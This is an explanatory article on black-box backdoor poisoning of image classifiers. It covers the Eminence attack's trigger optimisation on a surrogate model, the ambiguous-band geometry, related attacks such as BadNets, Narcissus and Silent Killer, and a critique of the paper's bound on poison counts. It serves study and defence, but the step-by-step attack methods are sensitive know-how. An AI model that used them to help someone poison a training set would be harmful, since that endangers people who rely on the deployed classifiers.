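# Black-box backdoor attacks that use one faint trigger to exploit weak decision boundaries

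## What a backdoor attack is and what the attacker is assumed to know

A backdoor attack tampers with an image classifier so that it works normally until a particular pattern appears in a picture, and then gives an answer the attacker chose in advance. The attacker usually plants the backdoor in the classifier's training pictures. Suppose a company uses face recognition to open its doors, and someone slips about 50 doctored photographs into a training set of some 600,000. Each shows a face with the same black-framed glasses blended over it and is labeled with the name of the same senior employee. The company trains its model, tests it on ordinary photographs and finds nothing wrong. When a stranger later puts on the glasses, the model identifies the stranger as that employee and the door opens.

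The door is hypothetical, but the numbers come from an experiment that Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) report in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. They added around 50 such images to a face-recognition training set of that size, and the resulting model identified more than 90% of the faces with the pattern as the chosen person. The attack also worked with real glasses in front of a camera.

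Earlier the same year, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) had published *BadNets*, which describes what NIST (2025), the US standards agency, counts as the first backdoor poisoning attack. Their traffic-sign detector classified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when the signs had a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on them. Its average accuracy on signs without the square was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for an untampered detector.

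Much of the work since then has tried to use fainter patterns and fewer altered images, while assuming the attacker knows less about the victim. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) go about as far in that direction as anyone in *The Eminence in Shadow*. They report that their attack, Eminence, generally succeeds at least 90% of the time after altering 0.01% of the training images. It uses one faint pattern, which they optimise on a substitute model.

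### Where the attacker gets in

Building an image classifier starts with people collecting images and labeling each one with a class, such as cat, truck or stop sign. A training program then adjusts the network's weights, which are its internal numbers, until the network's answers match the labels. The developers test the network on images they held back from training, then put it to use.

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) sorts attacks by how much of this sequence the attacker controls. In *BadNets*, the attacker controls nearly all of it. That attacker is a contractor who trains a model for a customer, or a stranger who uploads a finished model for others to download, and can change the learning settings or even write the weights by hand. The attackers in the face-recognition experiment and in Eminence have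 only partial control, because someone else trains the model. They can supply images and, in some versions, the labels too.

The attacker needs a victim who accepts data from outsiders. Feng and colleagues consider cloud providers, industrial laboratories and dataset curators who scrape the web, take third-party uploads or pay crowdsourced annotators. How easily an outsider could get images into a real dataset is a separate empirical question.

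Poisoning the training data achieves nothing unless the attacker can also present the trigger pattern to the model after deployment. NIST remarks that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both the training data and the data the model receives later. This limits who could benefit from one, since someone who can plant images in a public dataset may have no way to show images to the deployed model.

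### Triggers, labels and counts

The trigger is the change to an image that sets off the backdoor. It can be a sticker, a pair of glasses, a slight warping of the picture or a faint pattern spread over every pixel. The target class is the class the attacker wants the model to assign to triggered images.

The poison rate is the share of training images that the attacker has altered. A rate of 0.01% means five images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, and ten in TinyImageNet, which has 100,000. The altered images can make up a much larger share of a single class. CIFAR-100 also has 50,000 training images but only 500 per class, so five altered images that all carry the target label make up about 1% of that class.

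Attackers had already used a poisoning rate of about 0.01% in 2017, when Chen and colleagues doctored 50 photographs, or about 0.008% of their training set. They needed only five for the narrower aim of making the model misidentify pictures resembling one particular input. Eminence claims to add a trigger so faint that people overlook it, and to work with a similar share of a training set less than a tenth the size.

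Two measurements show whether an attack has worked. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary images without a trigger, and a successful attack leaves it about the same as it would be without the attack. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. Guo and colleagues exclude images that already belong to the target class from this rate. The formula in Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues' survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), does not include this exclusion. The difference matters mostly for weak attacks. On CIFAR-10, a trigger that did nothing would still score around 10% if images from the target class were counted.

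Improving one of the two measurements can worsen the other. On handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found that adding more poisoned images made the backdoor more reliable but also raised the error rate on clean images. An attacker therefore has a reason to keep the poison rate low, besides the risk that somebody notices.

Attacks also differ in whether the attacker changes the labels. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to an image and mislabels it, for example by labeling a truck as "cat". Because a person looking through the data could notice the wrong label, Guo and colleagues expect dirty-label poisoning to fail against a trainer who inspects the training set, unless the poisoned share is tiny. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned images keep their correct labels, so the model has to learn the backdoor without any "explicit inconsistency" between image and label (*Does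 Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, 2026).

Clean-label poisoning also suits an attacker who can submit files but can't control how others label them. NIST gives the example of malware samples that anyone can send to a threat-intelligence platform, where antivirus software supplies the labels. But clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples. Feng and colleagues designed Eminence to work in both modes.

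### Features, prototypes and boundaries

A classifier reduces each image to a list of numbers, called its features (512 of them in ResNet-18, a common network). In its last step, it turns those features into an answer. Suppose the list has just two numbers, so each image can be drawn as a dot on a sheet of paper, and the only classes are cats and dogs. After training, the cat pictures form one cloud of dots and the dog pictures form another. The average position of the dots in each class is called the class prototype.

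The last step gives each class a score, which is a weighted sum of the features: w₁·z + b₁ for cats and w₂·z + b₂ for dogs, where z stands for the features and training settles the w's and b's. The higher score wins. The decision boundary is the set of points at which the scores tie:

(w₁ − w₂)·z + (b₁ − b₂) = 0

On the sheet of paper this boundary is a straight line, and with 512 features it is a flat surface in 512 dimensions. In terms of raw pixels it is far from flat, because the network's earlier layers transform the picture in complicated ways.

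Most dots lie well inside their own cloud, and few lie in the gap. Feng and colleagues define an ambiguous band, a strip of features about midway between two class prototypes. The strip depends only on the two averages, while the boundary depends on the trained weights, so they can lie close together without coinciding. Eminence rests on the idea that very few genuine images determine where the boundary runs near this band, so a handful of poisoned ones can shift it.

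Adding a trigger to an image moves the dot that represents it. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, write the average movement as a vector v and measure the push towards the target class t, relative to a rival class k, as (wₜ − wₖ)·v. They treat any positive push as enough to cross the boundary, which is a little loose because the push must exceed the rival class's initial lead. In a backdoored model, training on poisoned images has made one otherwise meaningless pattern determine the predicted class, either because the pattern now moves the dot further or because the boundary is now closer.

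Backdoors also differ from adversarial examples, which are altered images that fool a model trained without tampering. Gu and colleagues compare adversarial examples to bugs, whereas an attacker plants a backdoor on purpose.

### "Black-box" and what the attacker knows

The term "black-box" describes two different kinds of attacker. In black-box poisoning, the term Chen and colleagues used, the attacker can add training data but cannot see or control the victim's model or its training. The model typically does not exist yet when the attacker adds the data.

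Elsewhere, "black-box" describes an attacker who faces a finished model. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, defines black-box access as the ability to send a model inputs and see only its outputs. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) applies that meaning to backdoors. Its attacker can query the model but cannot change the training data or look inside the model, and has to exploit a bias the model already has. NIST defines a black-box attacker as having minimal or no knowledge of the system and perhaps query access, which covers both this attacker and one who poisons the training data and need never query the model. Eminence is an attack of the second kind, black-box poisoning.

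Even among attackers who poison training data, the term "black-box" doesn't specify how much the attacker knows about that data. The attacker in the 2017 face-recognition experiment had access to no training images except the ones added. In *Diversity Matters* (2026), a "black-box" attacker has the entire clean training set and lacks only knowledge of the victim model's architecture, parameters and training procedure. These assumptions are so different that a success rate under one is weak evidence of how well an attack would work under the other.

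Feng and colleagues set out three levels of knowledge:

- **White-box:** the attacker knows the victim's architecture and the distribution of its data.
- **Gray-box:** the attacker knows the task and the kind of data, and can guess the family of model but not the exact architecture.
- **Black-box:** the attacker has no direct knowledge of task, model or data and relies on public substitutes and synthetic data.

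At every level of knowledge, the attacker can only poison data. The attacker also has a small dataset and a surrogate model, which is a pretrained network used in place of the victim's to optimise the trigger. In the white-box case, the surrogate shares the victim's architecture. This white-box attacker is weaker than NIST's, who knows the full system, including the training data and training settings.

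Taken literally, the black-box level cannot quite hold for a dirty-label attack, because an attacker who labels an image "speed limit" must know that the victim has such a class. The tests also don't fully match the definition. The experimental setup describes the black-box case only as a deliberate difference between the attacker's and the victim's architectures. The discussion of results also mentions mismatched data, but the setup does not specify any. Since the gray-box attacker already uses a different architecture, it is hard to tell how the two sets of results differ. It is safer to conclude that the black-box results show transfer to an unfamiliar network, and that success against a wholly unknown task has yet to be shown.

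### Two things called "universal"

Feng and colleagues call their trigger universal, meaning that one fixed pattern works on any input image. The attacker can prepare it once and reuse it instead of making a separate trigger for each image.

Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, use "universal" in a different sense, to mean a backdoor that can send an image to any class the attacker chooses. "All-target backdoor" is a clearer name for this. They give each class its own trigger, which in one version is a small black-and-white grid that encodes the class. Similar classes get similar codes so that learning one helps the model learn the others. They estimate that poisoning every class separately would have required altering more than 10% of the dataset. Their method needed about 0.15%, although with 6,000 classes the success rate fell to 47%. Lin and colleagues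 pursue the same goal with triggers that are hard to see.

An attack can have both properties, since each of those grids works on any image. But Eminence is universal only in that it uses one trigger for all images, and it targets a single class. Its poison rate is therefore not directly comparable with that of an attack that targets a thousand classes at once.

### Where a defender can look

Guo and colleagues distinguish three places to look for a backdoor: the training data, the images that arrive once the model is in use, and the trained model itself. Which of these the defender can examine depends on who the attacker is. A customer who receives a model from a dishonest contractor never sees the training data. An attacker who can only supply data has the least access, and the trainer, who is then on the defending side, can examine all three.

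In *SCR* (2026), a paper on finding poisoned samples, the defender has the full training set, controls the training and holds a few labelled images known to be clean, but does not know whether the data is poisoned or, if it is, the poisoning rate, trigger or target class. Inspecting the images by hand would help little when so few are poisoned. If five of 50,000 images were poisoned, an inspector who examined 1,000 at random would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of seeing at least one of them, and would still have to recognise it.

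## How the trigger is made on a substitute model

An attacker who can add only five images to a training set of 50,000 cannot teach a model to recognise a trigger by repetition alone. In Eminence and several related attacks, the attacker therefore designs the trigger in advance on a surrogate model, so that the victim's network will respond to it strongly. The trigger needs to be a pattern that has much the same effect on a picture of a frog as on a picture of a truck. Researchers had already found such patterns in studies of unpoisoned networks.

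### Why one pattern can affect many images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single small change, v, that would alter a classifier's answer when added to almost any image. They required v to stay below a size limit and to change the answer for at least a chosen share of images. Their algorithm builds v up one image at a time. Whenever the current v fails on an image, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that moves the altered image to the decision boundary, adds it to v, and trims the result if it is too large.

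Tests of the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, let no pixel change by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The resulting patterns changed the answers of six networks on between 78% and 94% of images not used to make them. On one network, the universal pattern changed about 85% of answers, while random noise of the same overall size changed 10%.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explain this geometrically. The shortest route from an image to the decision boundary meets the boundary at a right angle. A single small change can work on many images only if their shortest routes point in related directions. They collected these routes for many images and found that most lay close to a small subspace, so a limited set of directions could nearly reproduce them. Moving images in a random direction drawn from a subspace of just 100 dimensions changed nearly 38% of the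 model's answers, although an ImageNet picture has around 150,000 dimensions, one for each pixel value.

A year later, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) turned this into theorems in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*. They first treated the boundary near each image as flat. Suppose every image is at distance 1 from the boundary and the shortest paths to it all lie in an m-dimensional subspace. For most images, either adding or subtracting one shared perturbation then changes the model's answer. The size of this perturbation grows with √m, whereas random noise needs a size that grows with √d, where d is the number of pixel values. Ignoring constants, for m = 100 and d = 150,000, these sizes are 10 and about 390.

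The flat model is too weak for deep networks. The routes from images to the boundary spread over more dimensions than there are classes, so the theorem guarantees only patterns much larger than the ones that work in practice. The analysis was therefore extended to curved boundaries. Where the boundary bends towards an image, a sideways step crosses it sooner, and if it bends this way along the same directions for many images, a small universal pattern must exist. In a test on a small network, these directions were found using 100 CIFAR-10 images. Random patterns drawn from them changed the network's answer on nearly 85% of new images, more than patterns drawn from the flat model's directions did.

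Networks vary in how much they have this weakness. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) describes the boundaries of an ordinary handwritten-digit network as largely linear, and finds that the shared direction disappears in adversarially trained networks, which are trained on deliberately altered images. The linear boundaries conflict less with the 2017 paper than they seem to, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also found the boundary nearly flat in most directions and strongly curved in only a few. The loss of the shared direction is a more serious limit, because it suggests that the geometric account describes conventional training and may not apply to a victim who trains differently.

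Another account concerns features instead of boundaries. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes work that compared the class scores of a clean image, a universal pattern and the two added together. The scores for the combination correlated strongly with those for the pattern and only weakly with those for the image, so the network apparently treated the faint pattern as the main content of the picture. This account is more directly relevant to Eminence, which optimizes its trigger to override any picture it is added to.

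The attacker also needs a pattern made on one network to work on another. In the 2016 experiments, patterns changed between 39% and 74% of answers on networks other than the one used to make them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues later found that different networks partly share the directions in which their decision boundaries curve. A surrogate is therefore a reasonable but imperfect guide to an unseen victim network. The requirement is also weaker for a backdoor, because the pattern need not change any answers until poisoned training has tied it to a class.

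### The ambiguous band

Feng and colleagues want their trigger to move images into the gap between classes, and they define the gap with a formula. Take two classes with prototypes μ₁ and μ₂. An image with features z gets the score

s(z) = (z − (μ₁ + μ₂)/2) · (μ₁ − μ₂)

and lies in the ambiguous band if s(z) is between −ε and ε, where ε is a chosen tolerance. The first bracket measures how far z is from the midpoint between the prototypes. Multiplying by the second keeps only the part of that displacement that runs along the line joining them.

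Suppose again that there are only two features, with the cat prototype at (4, 0), the dog prototype at (0, 0) and a tolerance of 0.5. The midpoint is (2, 0) and the difference between the prototypes is (4, 0). An image at (2.1, 3) is displaced from the midpoint by (0.1, 3), so it scores 0.1 × 4 + 3 × 0 = 0.4 and is inside the band. An image at (3.5, 0) is displaced by (1.5, 0), so it scores 6 and is well outside it, on the cat side.

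A score of zero means that the image is equally far from both prototypes. Multiplying out the squared distances gives

s(z) = ½(‖z − μ₂‖² − ‖z − μ₁‖²)

which is zero exactly when the two distances match. For the image at (2.1, 3), the squared distances are 13.41 to the dog prototype and 12.61 to the cat prototype, and half the difference is 0.4, as before.

A point can be equally far from both prototypes and still be very far from each. In the example, the band contains every point whose first feature is between 1.875 and 2.125, whatever the second feature is, so it includes (2, 1000). With 512 features, the band is thin in one direction and unlimited in the other 511.

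The definition does not guarantee that the band is sparse. If the model also recognised rabbits and their prototype were at (2, 5), the middle of the rabbit cloud would lie inside the cat–dog band. However, Feng and colleagues report that the band held a negligible fraction of training features in the networks they trained.

The slab also might not contain the classifier's real boundary. If training put the cat–dog boundary at a first feature of 2.6, perhaps because the cats were more tightly clustered than the dogs, every point in the slab would be on the dog side. An image there would be midway between the averages but not close to the classifier's boundary.

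The tolerance also depends on the scale of the features. The formula does not divide by the distance between the prototypes, so the same ε gives a thinner slab when they are further apart. The slab extends 0.125 on each side of the middle in the example, but would extend only 0.0125 if the prototypes were 40 apart. The paper's later proof does divide by the distance, so (2.1, 3) would score 0.1 there instead of 0.4. Anyone comparing tolerances between the two parts of the paper has to convert them first.

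Eminence aims for a point that lies in the band of every pair of classes. With cats, dogs and rabbits at the positions above, only (2, 2.1) is equally far from all three, and if we added a fourth class, there would usually be no such point with only two features. More features make it possible to handle more classes. Ten classes impose nine conditions, which are easy to satisfy with 512 features. A thousand classes would impose 999, so usually no point would be equally far from all of them, but a region would still qualify if the tolerance is generous.

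### Stage one: pulling different images together

The attacker starts with a random pattern, φ, and blends it into each image x from a small local dataset:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αφ

The weight α sets how strongly the pattern shows. If α were 0.1, blending a pixel of brightness 200 with a pattern value of 50 would give 185. A separate limit applies to the pattern's own values, not directly to how much the picture changes.

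The surrogate then converts the blended images into features, and the optimisation adjusts φ to reduce the average distance between them:

average of ‖F(x′ᵢ) − F(x′ⱼ)‖ over different images i and j

Here F is the part of the surrogate that produces features, and it stays fixed. If the features of a triggered cat image and a triggered dog image start out 4 units apart and end up 0.3 apart, the pattern is working well. To save computation, the implementation compares the images in each batch with one anchor image from that batch instead of comparing every pair. Feng and colleagues claim that triggered images spread less than clean ones, but do not expect them all to land on the same point.

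Blending the same pattern into two images barely makes them more alike in raw pixels. The pattern cancels when one blended image is subtracted from the other, leaving (1 − α) times their original difference. If the surrogate were purely linear, every pattern would shrink the feature distances by exactly this factor, and there would be nothing to optimise. One pattern can bring the features closer together than another only because of the network's nonlinear parts.

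Many networks contain units that output zero whenever their input is negative. Suppose one such unit receives 3 for a cat picture and 1 for a dog picture, which helps the network tell them apart. A pattern that lowers both inputs by 4 makes the unit output zero for both, so it no longer distinguishes them. A pattern that does this to many units hides much of the difference between the pictures. This fits the survey's observation that universal patterns can dominate an image's own features.

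The objective contains no labels, target class or decision boundary, so an attacker could make the pattern before deciding which class to target. Nothing in the objective pushes the images toward the ambiguous band either, so something else must move them there.

Feng and colleagues mix images from many classes in each batch and add the same pattern to all of them. They argue that a pattern favouring one prototype would raise the loss for images from the other classes, so the optimisation has to settle on a neutral direction, which places the cluster between the classes.

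A weak pattern could plausibly make triggered images cluster midway between the class prototypes. In the two-feature example, suppose a faint pattern can move an image by at most 2 units. A typical cat at (4, 0) and a typical dog at (0, 0) can then meet only at the midpoint, (2, 0). If the pattern can move them by 4 units, they can also meet at the cat prototype. The objective gives both outcomes the same perfect score because the distance between the two images is zero in each case. Any neutrality therefore comes from the pattern's limited reach, and the paper's proof that the cluster lies in the band assumes the balance between prototypes.

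Balance may not be the usual outcome. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their universal patterns sent most images to a few dominant labels, even though the algorithm had no target class. Their objective rewarded changed answers instead of closeness, so this result does not refute Feng and colleagues, but it shows that a pattern shared by all classes can still favour some of them. Measuring the distance from the cluster's centre to each prototype, on both the victim's network and the surrogate, would test for balance directly.

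### Stage two: giving the cluster a label

The attacker then adds the finished trigger to a few images, relabels them if the attack is dirty-label, and gets them into the training set.

A tight cluster helps because the last step of the network is linear. Let t be the target class and k a rival. When the features move from z to z′, the target's lead over the rival changes by at most

‖wₜ − wₖ‖ × ‖z − z′‖

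where the w's are the classes' weights in the last step. Suppose the first factor is 1 and no two triggered images are more than 0.2 apart. Once training has given the target class a lead of more than 0.2 on a single poisoned image, every other triggered image must get the same answer, including ones the model has never seen. If triggered images were as scattered as clean ones, a label on a triggered frog would tell the model little about a triggered truck.

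The cluster's location also affects how many clean images compete with the mislabelled ones. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so if the cluster sat on the frog prototype, five images labelled "cat" would have to compete with thousands of frog images in the same region. In a sparsely populated gap, they would have little competition, and moving the boundary past them should disturb few clean images. Feng and colleagues' mathematical argument for how few images are needed to move the boundary depends on its own assumptions.

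Both advantages have to carry over to the victim's network, which learns its own features from scratch. Images that are close together on the surrogate may be further apart there. Training could also help the attacker, since a network trained repeatedly on the pattern with one label may learn to bring the triggered images together. The attacker cannot determine from the surrogate which effect will be larger.

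Feng and colleagues write that, in the clean-label version, the attacker keeps the original labels and the class regions bulge outwards to cover the band. The description of this stage does not specify which classes the poisoned images come from. Presumably they all have to come from the target class, as in other clean-label attacks, because labels from several classes would pull the cluster in several directions and it might not end up in the target class.

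### Two formulas that disagree

The paper also contains another objective, Equation 2, which minimises the squared distance between each triggered image's features and the prototype of the target class. According to the paper's algorithm, the attack instead optimises Equation 8, the class-neutral distance described above.

If dogs are the target, a perfect solution to Equation 2 puts every triggered image at (0, 0), where the band score is −8, far beyond the tolerance of 0.5. Equation 2 also requires the attacker to know the target class and have some idea of its prototype while making the trigger, and Equation 8 requires neither.

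Equation 8 is the better definition of Eminence. Equation 2 fits a different family of attacks, which pull features towards one prototype, and the paper later contrasts its own method with these. Equation 2 could charitably be read as the attack's ultimate aim, which is for triggered images to count as members of the target class, with Equation 8 describing the part the attacker can carry out beforehand. But the paper presents Equation 2 as what the attacker optimises.

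### Triggers aimed at the target class

Attacks in that other family use a trigger designed so that the surrogate already represents it as similar to the target class. Poisoned training then has to strengthen an existing tendency instead of creating a new one.

TUAP is the simplest case. *Silent Killer* (Lederer, Maimon and Rokach, 2023) describes it as a dirty-label attack in which the attacker uses a surrogate model to compute a universal perturbation that moves images from one source class to the target class. The attacker then adds the perturbation to source-class images and changes their labels to the target. Feng and colleagues use the same name for a different method, from a 2020 paper on video recognition, and list it as clean-label.

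Backdoors are much harder to plant when the poisoned images are correctly labelled. If a poisoned image shows a shark and is labelled "shark", the model can learn the label from the shark and ignore the trigger. Lederer and colleagues tried a clean-label version of TUAP and found that it worked well for some pairs of classes and poorly for others. They hypothesize that it fails when the ordinary features of the target class are easy to learn.

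Silent Killer, their own attack, deals with this by adjusting the poisoned images as well as the trigger. It relies on gradients. A gradient lists how sensitive the model's error is to each of its weights, and training uses it to decide how to change them. The attacker computes one gradient for the poisoned images with their correct labels, which is what the victim will train on. Another describes what the attacker would like the model to learn, namely that source-class images with the trigger belong to the target class. The attack then alters the poisoned images slightly to minimise

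1 − cos(angle between the two gradients)

If the victim's and attacker's gradients are (3, 4) and (4, 3), their cosine is 0.96 and one minus the cosine is 0.04, so a training step that helps the victim also helps the attacker. If the gradients are at right angles, the result is 1 and the victim's training doesn't help the attacker.

This precision requires more information, and Lederer and colleagues assume the attacker has access to the victim's training set. They call the attack black-box because the attacker does not know the victim's architecture. Silent Killer also works on only one source class and one target class at a time. Its trigger can be reused across images of the source class, whereas Eminence aims to redirect every kind of image.

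In *NARCISSUS* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022), the attacker needs only examples of the target class and some public images from a related task, with no training images from the other classes. The attacker first trains a surrogate on the public images so that it learns generally useful features, then briefly continues training it on the target class. To switch targets later, the attacker only has to repeat the short final step.

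The attacker optimises the trigger to minimise the surrogate's error on target-class images that carry it. The surrogate probably classifies most of those images correctly already, so the optimisation makes them even more typical of their class. Zeng and colleagues describe the resulting pattern as pointing towards the inside of the target class. The attacker then adds the trigger to a few target-class images, keeping their correct labels, and may magnify it at test time.

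In the two-feature example, a Narcissus trigger for cats would push images to the right, towards the cat cloud and deeper into it, while an Eminence trigger is supposed to bring cats and dogs together in the middle. The two papers also give opposite explanations for why triggers transfer between networks. Zeng and colleagues say their trigger depends mainly on where target-class images gather and less on decision boundaries. Feng and colleagues attribute transfer to a boundary weakness that different networks share. Since both designs transfer, transfer alone is poor evidence for either explanation.

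IU, the attack by Lin and colleagues that can target any class, needs a separate trigger for each class. It starts from the class codes that Schneider and colleagues devised and links classes with similar codes in a graph. A graph convolutional network, which lets linked classes influence each other's triggers, then produces all the triggers together. Training balances making the surrogate assign each triggered image to the intended class against keeping the image visually close to the original.

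Linking the classes matters because each class has so few poisoned images. IU's lowest reported poison rate on ImageNet is 0.16%, which is about 2,000 images, or two per class.

Lin and colleagues also want each trigger to push consistently against all rival classes, so they divide the average push by the standard deviation of the pushes. Pushes of 3, 3 and 3 have the same average as pushes of 9, 1 and −1, but the −1 means that the second trigger moves images the wrong way relative to one rival. Their attacker can read and alter the whole training set, which is far more access than Eminence assumes.

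### Searching without gradients

All the methods so far use the surrogate's gradients to improve the trigger. Three others try out candidate triggers and keep the better ones. The stated reason is that this suits a black-box attacker, who has no gradients from the victim. That doesn't fully explain the choice, because the attacker in Eminence and Narcissus also lacks the victim's gradients and uses the surrogate's instead.

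The more important difference is how the attacker judges a trigger. Eminence and Narcissus measure its effect on a fixed surrogate that was never trained on it. The search methods poison some data with each candidate, briefly train a surrogate on that data and check how well it has learned the backdoor. This is closer to what will happen to the victim. It also takes a lot of computation, since every candidate needs its own round of training, so the methods restrict the trigger to a small number of adjustable values.

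In *Color Backdoor*, Jiang, Li and colleagues shift the colour of every pixel by the same amount, so the trigger needs only three values and the object keeps its shape. They look for the best shift with particle swarm optimisation, in which a group of candidate shifts moves through the search space, each drawn towards the best position it has found and the best the group has found. The score combines the surrogate's error on poisoned images with penalties for looking unnatural. A genetic algorithm and a grid search also found effective shifts but took longer, which suggests that the small search space matters more than the choice of algorithm.

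Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm*, treat a picture as a sum of waves, where slow waves carry broad shading and fast ones carry fine detail. Their trigger slightly changes the strength of a few slow waves, because compression and blurring mostly remove the fast ones. They call their search for the trigger simulated annealing, a method that normally accepts some worse candidates early on to avoid getting stuck. But in the published steps, each candidate is a new random draw, kept only if it beats the best so far, so the search is closer to repeated random guessing.

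*LADDER*, a later attack by Liu, Qiao and colleagues at the same university, keeps the slow waves but drops the single score. It evaluates each trigger on how well the surrogate learns it, how much it changes the image and how slow its waves are. Combining these into one number would require the attacker to choose weights, and in the paper's demonstration a small change in the weights could switch the result from a faint but ineffective trigger to an effective but conspicuous one.

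LADDER instead discards a trigger only when another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Suppose trigger A fails on 2% of images and has size 0.5, B fails on 5% and has size 0.3, and C fails on 6% and has size 0.4. LADDER discards C because B fails less often and is smaller, but keeps A and B because neither is better on both measures. It then creates new candidates by mixing and randomly altering the triggers it kept. Some compromises are useless, such as an invisible trigger that never works, so the attacker also specifies a preferred range and the search favours triggers near it.

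The colour and low-frequency attacks use a poison rate of 5% by default, 500 times that of Eminence. Keeping the number of poisoned images very low is not the main aim of this approach. The attack in *Everyone's a little bit racist* uses genetic search to find changes to the input that exploit a deployed model's existing biases, and it needs no poisoning.

### Choosing the images instead of the trigger

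An attacker can also target the decision boundary using any existing trigger. In confidence-driven sampling, the attacker trains a surrogate on clean data and poisons the images that the surrogate classifies with the lowest confidence. An image scored 51% cat and 49% dog is a better candidate than one scored 99% cat, because it is already near the boundary.

In a related step, Silent Killer (Lederer et al.) poisons the images with the largest gradients, the ones that would change the surrogate's weights most.

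Feng and colleagues are less clear about whether Eminence selects the images it poisons. Their formal description draws these images from the ambiguous band, and their account of the dirty-label version refers to each "selected boundary sample". But the trigger is meant to move any image into the band, whatever its class, and the published algorithm has no selection step. If the attack does choose images that are already near the boundary, some of its success could come from that choice rather than the trigger. Comparing the same trigger on randomly chosen images and on boundary images would separate the two effects.

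## Theory: how few poisoned images can move a decision boundary

Feng and colleagues support their attack with two mathematical results. Proposition 1 is about how many poisoned images it takes to move a decision boundary, and Proposition 2 is about where the trigger puts images in feature space. These results give a reason to think that a small number of poisoned images could change how a network classifies other images. They don't show that five mislabelled images in a training set of 50,000 are enough, and some of their assumptions are false for deep networks.

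### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how much a trained model would change if one training image were left out, without retraining the model. The technique comes from statistics. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) used it to find the training examples most responsible for a model's prediction, and to make poisoned training images that look the same as the originals.

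The method, as described in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), is to give one example z slightly more weight in training and work out how fast the trained model's weights, θ, move in response:

rate of movement = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

Here ∇ℓ(z, θ) is the gradient of the model's error on example z, which gives the direction and strength of that example's pull on the weights. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the error over the whole training set curves upwards as the weights move away from their trained values. Multiplying by its inverse moves the weights further in directions where the error rises slowly. The training error is an average over N examples, so adding one example moves the weights by roughly 1/N times this amount.

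An average is the simplest model to try this on. If 99 numbers average 10 and we add the number 110, the average rises to exactly 11. The influence function predicts a rise of (110 − 10)/99, or about 1.01. The estimate is good because the new number is one among many and squared error has the same curvature everywhere.

A further step converts the change in the weights into a change in one prediction. Under the sign convention in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means removing the training example should lower the model's confidence in that prediction. An attacker wants a few poisoned images with large positive scores for the target class on every triggered picture.

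### Proposition 1, step by step

Feng and colleagues add up the influences of k poisoned images to estimate the total change in the weights:

Δθ ≈ −(η/N) H⁻¹ × (sum of the k gradients)

η is the step size of the training algorithm. Its presence here is odd, because an influence function compares two fully trained models, and under the proof's assumptions the step size does not affect where training ends. But η is only a constant factor, so it does not change how the result depends on k or N.

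The proposition makes two claims about the poisoned model. It should assign nearly every image in the ambiguous band to the target class, with a failure rate that shrinks exponentially as k grows. Its accuracy on clean images should also fall very little. The proof needs these assumptions:

- The network's last step is linear, no image's features are longer than R, and no image's gradient is larger than G.
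- The training error is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least λ in every direction and has a single lowest point.
- Few clean images are close to the boundary. The share whose lead over the nearest rival class is below t is at most νt, for some constant ν.
- Each poisoned image changes the weights independently of the others, and only by a limited amount.
- On average, each poisoned image pushes images in the band towards the target class.

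The last of these is missing from the paper's own list and appears midway through the proof, in a remark about how the attacker constructs the attack.

The proof first limits how far the weights can move. The combined pull of k images is at most kG, and dividing by the smallest curvature gives

‖Δθ‖ ≤ ηkG/(Nλ)

Feng and colleagues call this limit ρ. Doubling the number of poisoned images doubles it, and doubling the training set halves it.

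Suppose an image lies in the band and the target class trails the image's present class by at most ε, the band's tolerance. Poisoned image i changes the target's lead over that class by Yᵢ, which lies between −B and B and has mean μ (a single number, unrelated to the class prototypes). The model assigns the image to the target class once the Yᵢ add up to more than ε.

Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a sum of independent, bounded random amounts falls far short of its expected value. The expected total here is kμ, and the chance that the real total is less than half of that is at most

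e^(−ck), where c = μ²/(8B²)

If kμ/2 is greater than ε, half the expected total is enough to change the answer. The attack then fails on the image with probability at most e^(−ck).

The last step bounds how many clean images become misclassified. When the weights move by at most ρ, each class score changes by at most Rρ, so the lead of one class over another changes by at most 2Rρ. Only clean images with a smaller lead than this can become misclassified, and they make up at most 2νRρ of the total. For example, if ν is 0.2, at most 2% of clean images have a lead below 0.1. If five poisoned images each change any lead by at most 0.01, the total change is at most 0.05, and at most 1% of clean images become misclassified.

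As written, the formula limits all errors on clean images, which wrongly implies that a model trained without poisoning makes none. Reading it as a limit on only the errors that poisoning adds fixes this.

### Putting numbers into the bound

No single push can exceed B, so the average push μ can't either, and c is at most 1/8. A 95% guarantee requires e^(−k/8) to be no more than 0.05, which takes at least 24 poisoned images. With five images the guarantee is at most about 46%, and with ten it is at most about 71%. If the average push is only half the maximum, a 95% guarantee takes 96 images.

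Feng and colleagues, however, report in their introduction that five to ten poisoned images raise the probability above 95%. The proposition doesn't account for this result, but the two are consistent because an attack can do better than the proposition guarantees.

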